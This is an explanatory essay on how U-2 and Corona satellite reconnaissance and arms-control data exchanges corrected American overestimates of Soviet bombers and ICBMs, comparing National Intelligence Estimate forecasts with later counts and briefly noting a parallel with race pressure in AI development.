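# Satellite Reconnaissance and Arms-Control Data Exchanges as Correctives to Threat Inflation

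## Threat inflation, transparency and the four Cold War arrangements

Satellite reconnaissance and arms-control data exchanges gave the United States and the Soviet Union ways to count each other's nuclear forces during the Cold War. Before these existed, American officials relied largely on inference and more than once credited the Soviet Union with several times the weapons it had. *Threat inflation* is the error of estimating a rival's forces, progress or aims well above what the evidence supports or later counts confirm. It matters because people's beliefs about what a rival has or is about to have can push them to build more or faster, an effect called *race pressure*. Companies and governments developing artificial intelligence face a related problem today, since each can see only part of what the others are doing.

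### A closed country

By 1949 the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies had cut most of their contact with the outside world. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of its spy planes, lists what was hidden: bombers, ballistic missiles, submarines, nuclear weapons plants and most of the air defence system. Ordinary espionage (agents, travellers, wiretaps, opened post) yielded very little. From the late 1940s the United States sent in agents with forged identity papers, but the Soviet security services caught most of them and Washington suspended the effort in 1954 (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023, *Cold War in Space*). For some Soviet regions, the best maps available to the United States dated from the time of the tsars.

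Analysts questioned prisoners of war and German scientists who had come back from the Soviet Union, and they studied photographs the German air force had taken during the war. Kuhns (2022), who edited a collection of the early CIA papers, also lists embassy reports, the press and the analysts' own judgement. American aircraft made short dashes through gaps in Soviet radar coverage, one of them 450 miles inland, but Soviet fighters shot down US Navy planes near the borders in 1950 and 1951.

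On 31 October 1946, analysts at the CIA's predecessor issued a report that appears in CIA's *Assessing the Soviet Threat* as "Soviet Capabilities for the Development and Production of Certain Types of Weapons and Equipment". They warned that any attempt to estimate Soviet production ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork" (quoted in Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*), but still predicted that the first Soviet atomic bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. Over the next three years, their colleagues settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last report to repeat that forecast.

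This was an underestimate because the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore on Soviet territory. They gave too little weight to reports from a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, of shipments to the Soviet Union of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a material for extracting uranium metal. Total American production was three to five tons a year.

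So a lack of information can produce errors in either direction. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* lists several more American underestimates from the 1950s, including Soviet military spending and the number of medium bombers. But the two errors he considers most consequential, first about heavy bombers and then about missiles, were both overestimates, and a lack of information does not by itself explain that.

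### The bomber gap

American observers first saw the new Soviet long-range jet bomber, the M-4 or "Bison", in the spring of 1954. In 1955 they reported seeing more than 30 at an air show, but Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the same ten aircraft had circled out of sight and flown past several times. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, another CIA history, notes that later accounts blamed Soviet deception at the display for starting the "bomber gap" controversy. Early in 1956 the Air Force chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, testified in the Senate that Bisons already outnumbered B-52s, the new American heavy bombers. Between 1955 and 1957 the intelligence agencies projected a Soviet fleet of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. By Garthoff's figures the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 that it fitted out as tankers. The correction began with the U-2, a CIA aircraft built to fly above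 the reach of Soviet defences. According to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, U-2s made eight overflights between 20 June and 10 July 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union, and their photographs disproved an Air Force claim that almost 100 Bisons already existed. The photographs covered nine bomber bases and showed no Bisons. As the Cold War Museum points out, this meant that the Soviet Union had fewer of the bombers than analysts had supposed, not that it had none. The CIA still had to work through the evidence on Soviet aircraft factories, and the estimates did not come down fully until 1958.

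### Why the estimates ran high

*Worst-case planning* means preparing for the largest threat that the evidence cannot exclude, rather than the most likely one. The less evidence analysts have, the larger the force they cannot exclude, which is the most direct way that ignorance leads to threat inflation. Garthoff explains that erring upward seemed prudent inside the agencies, because underestimating the gravest threat could end in defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. The choice between planning for the likely threat and planning for the worst one belonged to elected officials and their advisers, but nobody put it to them directly. Intelligence officers often made it for them by building the hedge into the estimate. Readers could not easily tell how much of the final number was evidence and how much was caution, and a planner who added his own safety margin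 was hedging a second time.

The same habit shaped judgements about war. The US intelligence agencies give their joint written judgement in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), with dissents in footnotes. In one from November 1950, they warned of grave danger and placed the peak of Soviet relative strength in about 1952. Other estimates of the period described worst cases a year and a half to two years ahead, and the date stayed about that far ahead as the years passed.

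By contrast, Kuhns finds that CIA analysts kept telling the White House through the war scare of March 1948 and the Berlin blockade that a Soviet attack was unlikely. They had no better sources than anyone else but read the evidence more calmly. In April 1950 the CIA judged that even a stock of 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. But the State Department's intelligence office and all the military ones dissented, and within about two months the CIA had abandoned the judgement under pressure, as Garthoff relates.

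The agencies also stood to gain from a large threat. An understanding dating from the CIA's founding gave each armed service first claim on intelligence in its own field. The Air Force therefore estimated the Soviet bomber fleet while asking Congress for bombers, and the other agencies, including the CIA, at first accepted its projections. But budget interests do not explain all of the decade's errors about Soviet forces. Most came from the military services, and some were underestimates, including one of medium bombers, which did not help the Air Force's case. Garthoff blames thin information and mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military would "require". An officer who believed that heavy bombers win wars may simply have expected his Soviet counterpart to want as many as possible. Interest and sincere belief would both have led to high bomber estimates, and the surviving estimates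 do not show how much each contributed.

Soviet leaders made matters worse by boasting. A weaker state that fears attack gains from looking strong as long as nobody can count its weapons, and Soviet secrecy prevented a count. In April 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would have "very soon a guided missile with a hydrogen-bomb warhead" able to reach any point on earth. Analysts could not dismiss this, because such boasts sometimes contained a good deal of truth. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile able to reach the other superpower's territory. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) dates American worry about falling behind in missiles from that year. The "missile gap" that followed was a larger overestimate than the one about bombers.

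The *security dilemma* also inflates threats, because one side's defensive arming looks offensive to the other, which arms in turn. Muszyński-Sulima cites the American nuclear arsenal of the 1950s, which Washington built to defend the homeland but which plainly threatened the Soviet Union. The dilemma inflates estimates of aims more than estimates of numbers, and it can reinforce itself, since the rival's response then looks like proof of the original fear. In Garthoff's account, American estimators treated Soviet intentions and forces as fixed facts to discover, and almost never recognised that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. Only in the late 1950s and early 1960s could they acknowledge plainly that Soviet leaders had their own security worries.

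These mistakes wasted money and could also encourage a preventive attack. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, urged the president to consider a first strike, and Harry Truman's private journals suggest that he had considered one during the Korean War. Muszyński-Sulima draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who names two incentives for a preventive attack: the fear of losing the chance to strike, and the wish to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. An inflated estimate of a rival's growth strengthens the first incentive.

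### Four ways of looking

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial photography in 1955, but Khrushchev refused. The U-2 flew over the Soviet Union without permission until Soviet missiles brought one down on 1 May 1960. These flights were ordinary spying, whereas *accepted transparency* is observation that the observed side tolerates or agrees to. The four arrangements below moved towards accepted transparency in different ways. "National technical means" (NTM) is the treaty term for a state's own monitoring equipment, above all its reconnaissance satellites. A "launcher" is the pad, silo or vehicle that fires a missile.

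| Arrangement | Dates | Who sees what | Does the observed side consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona satellites | First film from orbit August 1960; last flights 1972 | The United States photographs Soviet territory and keeps the pictures secret | No agreement; toleration comes later |
| Treaty protection of national technical means | From 1972 | Each superpower watches the other with its own satellites; each promises not to interfere with the other's, and not to hide treaty-limited weapons from them | Yes, in writing, but with no say over what the satellites photograph |
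| Data exchanges | Agreed totals in 1979; detailed data under treaties of 1987 and 1991 | Each government gives the other figures on its own missiles and launchers, with locations and updates in the detailed exchanges; visiting inspectors check them | Yes; the observed side supplies the information itself |
| Open Skies treaty | Signed 1992, in force 2002 | Unarmed aircraft of one member photograph another member's territory; all members can obtain the images | Yes, for an agreed number of flights |

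Corona is the hardest of the four arrangements to classify. In 1957 the Soviet Union sent Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, over the United States without asking permission. Muszyński-Sulima argues that this precedent prepared the way for a regime of mutual surveillance that both sides tacitly accepted. However, tacit acceptance is weaker than a signed agreement, because a state that merely tolerates a satellite has not promised to leave its missiles uncovered.

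### Three separate questions

Accounts of this history often treat three separate claims as one: that observation corrected the estimates, that corrected estimates slowed the arms race, and that agreements did something spying could not. Each claim could be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

One can test whether observation corrected the estimates by comparing what the agencies wrote at the time with later counts, preferably counts that do not rely on the same photographs. This check suits numbers of bombers but not aims. In March 1963, with satellite film arriving regularly, the agencies judged in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, that the Soviet Union was not trying to outstrip or even match the United States in the number of its intercontinental weapons. A photograph of a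 launch site supports such a judgement only indirectly, because it shows what a government has built but not what it intends to build next.

Budgets, procurement decisions and statistical studies are needed to show whether corrected estimates reduced arming, because a government can learn that its rival is weak and still keep building to satisfy contractors and allies or to stay ahead. Even for the bomber gap, the evidence is mixed. The Cold War Museum credits the 1956 photographs with letting the administration trim Air Force requests for more B-52s. But the programme was so secret that, by Pedlow and Welzenbach's account, only a handful of senior members of Congress knew of it before May 1960. Other members doubted figures whose source they could not learn, and Muszyński-Sulima concludes that Congress kept defence budgets high regardless. The same article treats the later fall in American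 defence spending, as a share of national income, as a sign that Corona's pictures had calmed the rivalry. But that share also falls whenever the economy grows faster than the budget, so the decline is not sufficient evidence on its own.

The value of consent is the most difficult of the three to establish, because reconnaissance was already working without it. The U-2 had disproved the bomber gap, and Corona was returning film twelve years before any treaty protected it. A sceptic can fairly argue that the agreements only formalised what technology had already settled. But observation without consent had limits, as the U-2 showed. Eisenhower could not publish the pictures without admitting that he had violated Soviet airspace, and the Soviets could end the flights with a missile. Agreement might also give access to things that overhead cameras cannot see, such as the inside of a building.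 The evidence on consent lies in diplomatic and treaty records, especially where they allow a comparison between what a government declared and what the other side's satellites had already found. Formal models address the narrower question of when a state that fears attack would do better to let its rival observe it.

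## Soviet missile estimates before and after Corona

The "missile gap" was the belief, widespread in American politics from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs sooner and in far greater numbers than the United States. American analysts had tracked the test flights and knew that the Soviet missile worked, but not how many launchers were ready to fire it. Before the summer of 1961, they had not positively identified a single launcher outside the test range. They forecast the numbers anyway, and a later American count shows how far off they were.

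### Estimating launchers that nobody had seen

The best evidence came from test flights. The Soviet Union fired its first ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6, from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan towards the Kamchatka peninsula. A US radar in Turkey monitored the range, other stations recorded the missiles' radio signals to the ground, and a U-2 photographed the launch area in August 1957. The CIA consulted a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. Parkinson and Potter record that the panel correctly estimated the weights of the missile and its warhead.

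Test flights were much less useful for predicting how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan about an argument over this in August 1958. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. The official forecast at the time was 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960 and 500 a year or two after that. Colonel Lanphier of Convair, an American missile builder, said that in his company's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. He concluded that there must have been more than six tests. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted the other explanation, that the forecast was wrong.

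The Hyland panel found the same mismatch a year later. In November 1958 it had counted ten tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been 15. The panel therefore dropped the idea of a Soviet "crash" programme and called the pace "deliberate". But its estimate of the eventual force changed little, and it still thought that the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

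Analysts based their estimates of the missile force's size on factory output, although they had no direct evidence of how many missiles any factory was making. In NIE 11-8-59, which the agencies approved in February 1960, the low end of the forecast was the presumed output of one plant and the high end that of two. The range therefore reflected uncertainty about factories that the analysts had assumed. According to Kaplan, the bomber estimates of a few years earlier had gone wrong in a similar way, by assuming that the Soviet Union would build another plant for the Bison.

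CIA analysts used American experience to fill other gaps. Contractors told them what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and the analysts worked out what a Soviet force of 500 would need. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, estimated that it would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, and many factories. The comparison proved more useful as a test than as a forecast, because activity on that scale should have left traces and nobody could find any.

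Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles were more definite than the other evidence. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The US Army's intelligence chief did not accept it, and more than a year later he still saw no sign that Soviet factories had made more ICBMs than the test programme was using.

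The U-2 covered too little ground to settle the matter. It photographed both of the main missile test ranges but missed most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. Bird and Bird add that Eisenhower stopped the overflights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because of hopes for arms control and pressure from Soviet protests. By April 1960 an interagency working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range, and rated four others "possible" and none "probable". The U-2 that the Soviet Union shot down that May was on its way to two suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which later proved to be real.

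Politicians also disagreed about what an estimate was supposed to measure. In January 1960 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. A year earlier his predecessor had said that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for every American one. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the evidence had improved as well. But the change of yardstick alone would have lowered the estimate, because an estimate of what a rival could build assumes the worst case.

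### The forecasts and the later count

Parkinson and Potter set the forecasts of NIE 11-8-59 beside the number of launchers that the Soviet Union turned out to have had.

| Date | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers | Agreed forecast as a multiple of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | about 9 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35 to 50 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | about 7 to 9 |
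| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | about 4 to 5 |

The "actual" column comes from American analysis of the whole Soviet programme over the 1960s, not from Soviet archives. It is a much better count than anyone had in 1961, though it is not independent of satellite photography.

The error is largest for mid-1961, when the forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of SS-6 missiles and wait for a better one, but the analysts assumed wide deployment because the Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6. Although it was an excellent space rocket, the SS-6 was a poor weapon because it was enormous, needed a lot of fixed launch equipment, and burned a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. The ratio of forecast to actual missiles falls after 1961, partly because newer missiles arrived and the actual number began to climb towards the forecast.

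The other agencies made this error too. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range they accepted. The Air Force disagreed with them about later years because its intelligence chief believed the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and would keep building until it achieved it.

Six months later the agencies could not agree on a forecast at all. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, or NIE 11-8-60, they admitted that they had no direct evidence of the rate of production and had identified no operational launch site. They fell back on Soviet strategic ideas, general knowledge of Soviet factories and a "sense of the tempo" of the programme. They also tried to calculate how many missiles an attack on American bomber bases would require, but the answer swung so widely with the assumptions that they could not use it.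 In the end they drew up three illustrative programmes and let each agency choose:

- Programme A reached 400 launchers by mid-1963. Dulles thought it the closest to the truth.
- Programme B reached 700, and the Air Force chose it.
- Programme C reached 200, and the Army and Navy chose it.

The State Department and two Pentagon offices preferred a figure between A and B. Programme A was more than four times the later count of 91, B nearly eight times and C about twice. Even the Army and Navy figure for mid-1961, which Bird and Bird put at about 50, was roughly twelve times the real number.

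The Army and Navy came closest, but Kaplan gives a reason for caution in crediting them with better judgement. Both services were competing with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force would have undercut the Air Force's case for thousands of missiles of its own. The CIA discounted their low figures partly for that reason. But the Army also made an argument that holds whatever its motives were. The other agencies had searched for launch sites for two years and found none. The Army's intelligence chief wrote in a footnote that much of the direct evidence consisted of such "negative indications", and that the other agencies were overestimating because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient.

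NIE 11-8-61, issued in June 1961, lowered the estimates. The majority now thought that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers and would have 150 to 300 by mid-1963. The Air Force estimated at least 120 launchers then and 550 by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy estimated "a few" and 100 to 200. The majority's figure for the existing force was still 12 to 25 times too high, even though the same agencies had put the force at about ten missiles at the start of 1960. They had not seen dozens of new launchers since then, but they had assumed that the Soviet Union would build them, and eighteen months later they included those launchers in their estimate of the existing force. The State Department also asked for an estimate of the largest force that the Soviet Union *could* have, a measure used in earlier estimates.

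### How Corona worked

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, took pictures on film and dropped the film back to earth. CIA (1995), a volume of declassified documents on the programme, includes an internal history by Kenneth Greer that describes each step.

A Thor rocket lifted the satellite from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and flew south over the ocean, so that the wreckage of a failed launch would not land on a town. A second stage called Agena then pushed the satellite into an orbit that passed near both poles. The earth turns underneath such an orbit, so each circuit crosses a new strip of territory. The first successful mission, in August 1960, made 17 circuits in a day, seven of them over the Soviet Union or other closed countries.

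The camera's panoramic lens swept from side to side across the line of flight and recorded each sweep as a long strip of film. The ground moved past the satellite at about five miles a second, which would have blurred the pictures, so a mechanism in the camera compensated for the motion. Engineers also had to match the rate of the sweeps to the satellite's height and speed to avoid leaving gaps between the strips or wasting film on overlap. The first missions carried only about 20 pounds of film.

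Getting the film back was the most delicate part of the mission. At the end, the Agena tilted its nose down by 60 degrees and released a capsule containing the exposed film. Small jets spun the capsule to hold it steady, and a rocket slowed it so that it fell out of orbit. A one-second timing error moved the landing point by five miles. The capsule then shed its heat shield and opened a parachute, and an aircraft trailing a hook tried to catch it in mid-air near Hawaii. If the aircraft missed, the capsule floated for a while so that a ship could pick it up. A plug of compressed salt then dissolved and let in seawater, sinking the capsule before anyone else could find it.

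The Corona programme attempted twelve launches between February 1959 and June 1960 without recovering a single capsule. Acetate film tore in the vacuum and jammed the cameras until Eastman Kodak supplied a polyester film. The small rockets meant to spin the capsule tended to explode, so engineers replaced them with jets of cold gas. On 19 August 1960 a transport plane caught the first film capsule. The film covered a million square miles of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, including more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. It showed 64 airfields and 26 anti-aircraft missile sites, but no ICBM launchers. A mission in December gave the first view of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk in northern Russia.

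Interpreters identified the ground in each frame from the satellite's path and the time of the exposure. The detail they could see depended on ground resolution, roughly the size of the smallest object the film could distinguish from its surroundings. The volume's preface gives 40 feet for the first camera, although Greer describes the original design goal as 20 to 25 feet. Later models reached 10 feet by 1963, and the last, which flew from 1967 to 1972, reached 5 feet. From 1962 each satellite carried two cameras, one pointing slightly forward and one slightly back, so interpreters could view the ground in three dimensions.

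The early Corona film was much coarser than the U-2's, but ICBM launch sites were so large that an interpreter could recognise one without being able to make out a missile. The complex at Yur'ya, north-east of Moscow, had eight launchers in four pairs, with three to four nautical miles between one pair and the next. It also had its own rail spur and support buildings, with anti-aircraft missile sites nearby.

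### What an empty photograph proves

Bird and Bird describe the task facing American intelligence as proving a negative. A photograph could prove that a launcher existed, but a photograph of an empty forest proved only that no launcher was there that day, and the Air Force could always reply that the missiles were somewhere else. That reply was reasonable while the U-2 was the only source of photographs.

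Finding no launchers in satellite photographs becomes much stronger evidence of their absence as the cameras cover more of the country. Suppose that the Soviet Union had 120 launchers in mid-1961, as the Air Force believed, with eight at each of 15 complexes. If the complexes are scattered at random over the areas likely to contain them, and the cameras have covered a fraction *c* of those areas, the chance that none has been photographed is (1 − *c*) to the power of 15. This is about 0.21 with a tenth of the ground covered, so finding nothing would be unremarkable, but it falls to about 1 in 33,000 with half covered.

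By the same calculation, if there were only three complexes, a search with half coverage would miss all of them one time in eight. A search can therefore rule out a large force long before it can rule out a small one. This is a good reason for estimates to fall quickly at first and then stop somewhat above the true number, as they did.

The assumption of random scattering is generous, however, because a government that knows about the cameras can choose its sites with them in mind, cloud can cover the same region on every pass, and work on a site can begin the day after the satellite has gone over. Deliberate hiding is a harder problem. Intelligence officers in Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, gave briefings claiming that the Soviet Union had put ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If that is possible, no number of photographs without visible missiles counts against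 the claim. Bird and Bird say that only full coverage of every potential site would have amounted to proof. They are right about proof, but the estimate had to come down long before coverage was complete.

By early August 1961, only four of 17 camera missions had returned usable pictures, but those four had covered some 13 million square miles, nearly half of the total area of interest.

### The revision of September 1961

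The National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (NIE 11-8/1-61), issued on 21 September 1961, now put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies did not expect it to grow much in the coming months. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

Over the previous three months, analysts had also positively identified three missile complexes under construction, at Yur'ya, Yoshkar-Ola and Verkhnyaya Salda, and a possible fourth near Kostroma. Nobody had previously suspected Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma, and many of the places analysts had suspected turned out to have no missile complex.

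After finding a complex, the analysts had to decide whether it could fire anything yet, so they compared it with the test range at Tyuratam. Two older launch areas there, A and B, had railways that brought the huge SS-6 right up to massive pads. The newer Area C had a simpler pair of pads that missiles reached by road, and the complexes in the field looked like Area C. From the dimensions of the equipment at Area C and the pattern of test firings in 1961, the analysts concluded that it was meant for a new, smaller missile that was still in testing and would probably not enter service until the second half of 1962. The new complexes therefore most likely had no missiles to fire yet.

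The photographs also improved the forecast, because launch sites take a long time to build. Work at Yur'ya must have begun in the autumn of 1959, and the analysts expected it to finish early in 1962. At around two years per site, or 18 months with practice, most of what would be ready in mid-1963 was already under construction or about to start. For the high end, they assumed 25 launchers in service, eight complexes under way and four more begun by the end of the year. At eight launchers per complex, that gives 121. For the low end, they assumed 10 launchers and eight complexes in all, which gives 74. They rounded these to 125 and 75. The later count of 91 falls inside the range.

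The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was much better than any earlier one, partly because it looked less far ahead than the forecast made in February 1960. It still involved some guesswork, since the analysts had confirmed three complexes but assumed six to eight.

The estimate of the existing force, 10 to 25 launchers, was still two and a half to six times the later count of four. The analysts had set the upper figure to allow for a few complete but undetected complexes. Some of the remaining difference may be due to definitions, because they included launchers at the test range that could have fired at the United States in an emergency. David (2016), in *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief*, says that the Soviet Union only ever deployed four SS-6s, all at one complex. The United States had 63 ICBMs in service when the agencies revised their estimate. The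 gap had favoured the Americans all along, and the Kennedy administration made this public that October.

### Whether the satellites did it alone

Parkinson and Potter report that several other kinds of evidence already supported the same conclusion before the decisive satellite photographs arrived. At the end of their history, they still credit the satellites with ending the "dark era" of missile research.

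By early 1960, before Corona had returned any film, the slow rate of Soviet missile tests had led the agencies to drop the idea of a Soviet "crash" programme. Their forecast for mid-1961 was still at least 140 missiles.

On 24 October 1960, a new type of Soviet ICBM exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam. Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the Tyuratam area beginning the next day, followed by three months without a launch. Over the following months, agents reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed the existence of a new missile, later known as the SS-7, which was smaller than the SS-6 and used storable fuel. Every forecast so far had been based on wide deployment of the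 SS-6, but the Soviet Union had less reason to build launchers for it with a much better missile on the way.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, supplied the most direct testimony. He first met his handlers in April 1961, and a report of 16 May passed on his claim that the missile gap was a hoax. Penkovsky said that Khrushchev wanted the world to think he had a huge ICBM force but had practically none, though the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. He was correct on all these points, but he was passing on what senior officers believed, and the agencies had only his word for it. Three weeks after the report, the majority still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, although evidence from the launch-pad disaster and the first view of Plesetsk was also available.

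Between June and September, the agencies' upper estimate of the existing Soviet ICBM force fell from 100 to 25 in about fifteen weeks, mainly because of new satellite photographs. Photographs from June and July showed two ICBM complexes, and in early September the Hyland panel met again and concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational. No other source had led to a drop of that size, and none of the others could have located Yoshkar-Ola.

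Satellite photographs were necessary for the correction and contributed the most to it, but analysts relied on older methods to interpret them. Without the records of the test flights, an analyst looking at Yur'ya would have seen eight launchers nearing completion and might well have assigned SS-6s to them. Because the agencies knew that the Soviet Union was testing a new missile, with many failures, they could say that the pads were meant for that missile, which was not yet ready.

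The agencies did not lower all their missile estimates in 1961, which suggests that they did not cut the long-range estimate simply because the mood had changed. In August 1960 they had forecast 250 launchers by mid-1961 for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, most of which could reach Western Europe but not the United States. Satellite photographs then showed about 50 sites for these missiles, with some 200 pads, in a belt from the Baltic to Ukraine. This evidence broadly supported the forecast, and in the September 1961 National Intelligence Estimate the analysts kept their figure at 250 to 300 and said they were now more confident in it. They did correct one mistake, since they had thought these missiles were mobile and the photographs showed them at fixed sites.

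The Air Force looked at the same evidence and dissented again, estimating that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have 100 in mid-1962 and 250 in mid-1963. The last figure was nearly three times too high, but the Air Force had already lowered its forecast for mid-1963 considerably over successive estimates.

| Estimate | Agreed forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
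|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | 350–450 | 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | 400 (Dulles's choice; no agreed figure) | 700 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | 150–300 | 550 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | 75–125 | 250 |
| Later count | 91 | 91 |

Between June and September 1961, the photographs led the Air Force to cut its forecast by 55 per cent and the majority to lower the middle of its range by almost exactly the same proportion, from 225 to 100. The Air Force's number therefore remained about two and a half times the majority's.

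Its reasons for dissenting help to explain why. It argued that the Soviet Union could have adapted the new pads to fire the SS-6, not that the interpreters had misread the film. The other agencies accepted that this was technically feasible but thought it unlikely, because much of the launch equipment would have needed redesigning. The dissenting agency also pointed out that the SS-6 had been ready for deployment for more than 18 months and that the Soviet Union was still firing it, and argued that Khrushchev's aggressive foreign policy indicated that he already had a substantial force. Better photographs could eventually settle the argument about the pads, but they had no bearing on the argument from foreign policy, which relied on Khrushchev's confidence as evidence of missiles when, by Penkovsky's account, he was bluffing.

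## What satellite photographs could not settle

In 1968 American intelligence reported that no new ICBM complex had appeared in the Soviet Union over the past year. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* traces this confidence to Corona, since analysts believed the satellites would have photographed any complex that existed. A second satellite system, Gambit, had been taking close-up pictures of selected targets since 1963. Together the two systems ended most arguments about how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but they were much less help in determining what the weapons could do or what Soviet leaders would build next.

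| Object in the photograph | What analysts could establish | What they had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Location, size, stage of construction | Accuracy, number of warheads, whether a missile is inside |
| Submarine | Number of hulls and launch tubes | How many more the government will order |
| Launch site under construction | Layout, number of launch positions | Whether its missiles will be for use against aircraft or against other missiles |
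| Bomber | Number, dimensions | Range, intended targets |

Radio signals from Soviet test flights filled only some of these gaps. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that travel on one missile and separate to hit different targets. A MIRV test releases several objects in space, and so did an American reconnaissance satellite when it dropped its film capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, compared the objects' timing, weight, drag and propulsion and found nothing that would reliably tell them apart. *Breakout*, a 1976 draft by Harris for the US arms control agency, warned that negotiators were tempted to limit whatever they could verify, even when something harder to verify, such as accuracy, mattered more.

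### Forecasts that were too low

By the early 1970s, many critics of American defence policy held that officials habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then built weapons to match the inflated estimates. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this claim by comparing 51 forecasts from US defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972 with the forces the Soviet Union deployed. He chose these statements because they gave precise ranges and the secretaries used them to justify their programmes.

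| | ICBM launchers | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Midpoint of the range was too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of the range was too high | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average midpoint as a share of the actual force | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% |

The actual force exceeded the midpoint in 49 of the 51 cases, and in 42 it exceeded even the top of the range.

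His most revealing comparison is between forecasts for launchers already under construction and forecasts for those not yet begun. For launchers under construction, the forecasts were on average 3 per cent too low for ICBMs and 2 per cent too high for submarine missiles. For launchers not yet begun, the real increase was about three times the forecast for ICBMs and twice the forecast for submarine missiles. American officials were therefore very good at predicting the completion of launchers that satellites could see, but poor at predicting decisions Soviet leaders had yet to make.

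The intelligence agencies' estimates show the same error. In 1964, according to Garthoff, they expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, and the Air Force expected 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371. The agencies had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 and for the next four years, they also judged that the Soviet Union would not try to match the total number of American long-range missiles and bombers. In 1969 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes analysts struggling for most of the 1960s to find any standard that would explain the growth.

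Wohlstetter adds that embarrassment over the exaggerated missile gap had encouraged observers to go to the opposite extreme and underestimate Soviet missile forces. Observers also took pauses in Soviet construction to mean that the build-up had ended, when the cause may have been bad weather or the arrival of a new type of missile.

The 51 forecasts were not independent, because each year's statement covered many of the same future years and relied on much the same view of Soviet aims. They are strong evidence that one mistaken theory lasted for a decade, but weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate. Even so, they rule out the claim that American officials always inflated the threat. Wohlstetter himself concluded that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right.

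*Foreign Policy* printed several replies alongside the second part of Wohlstetter's article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that no serious analyst believed in "invariable" overestimation. They also thought Wohlstetter had been selective, because the threat from a missile force depends on accuracy and warheads per missile as well as the number of launchers. In 1970 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had said that the Soviet Union could have MIRVs by mid-1971, but the first Soviet MIRVs entered service in 1975.

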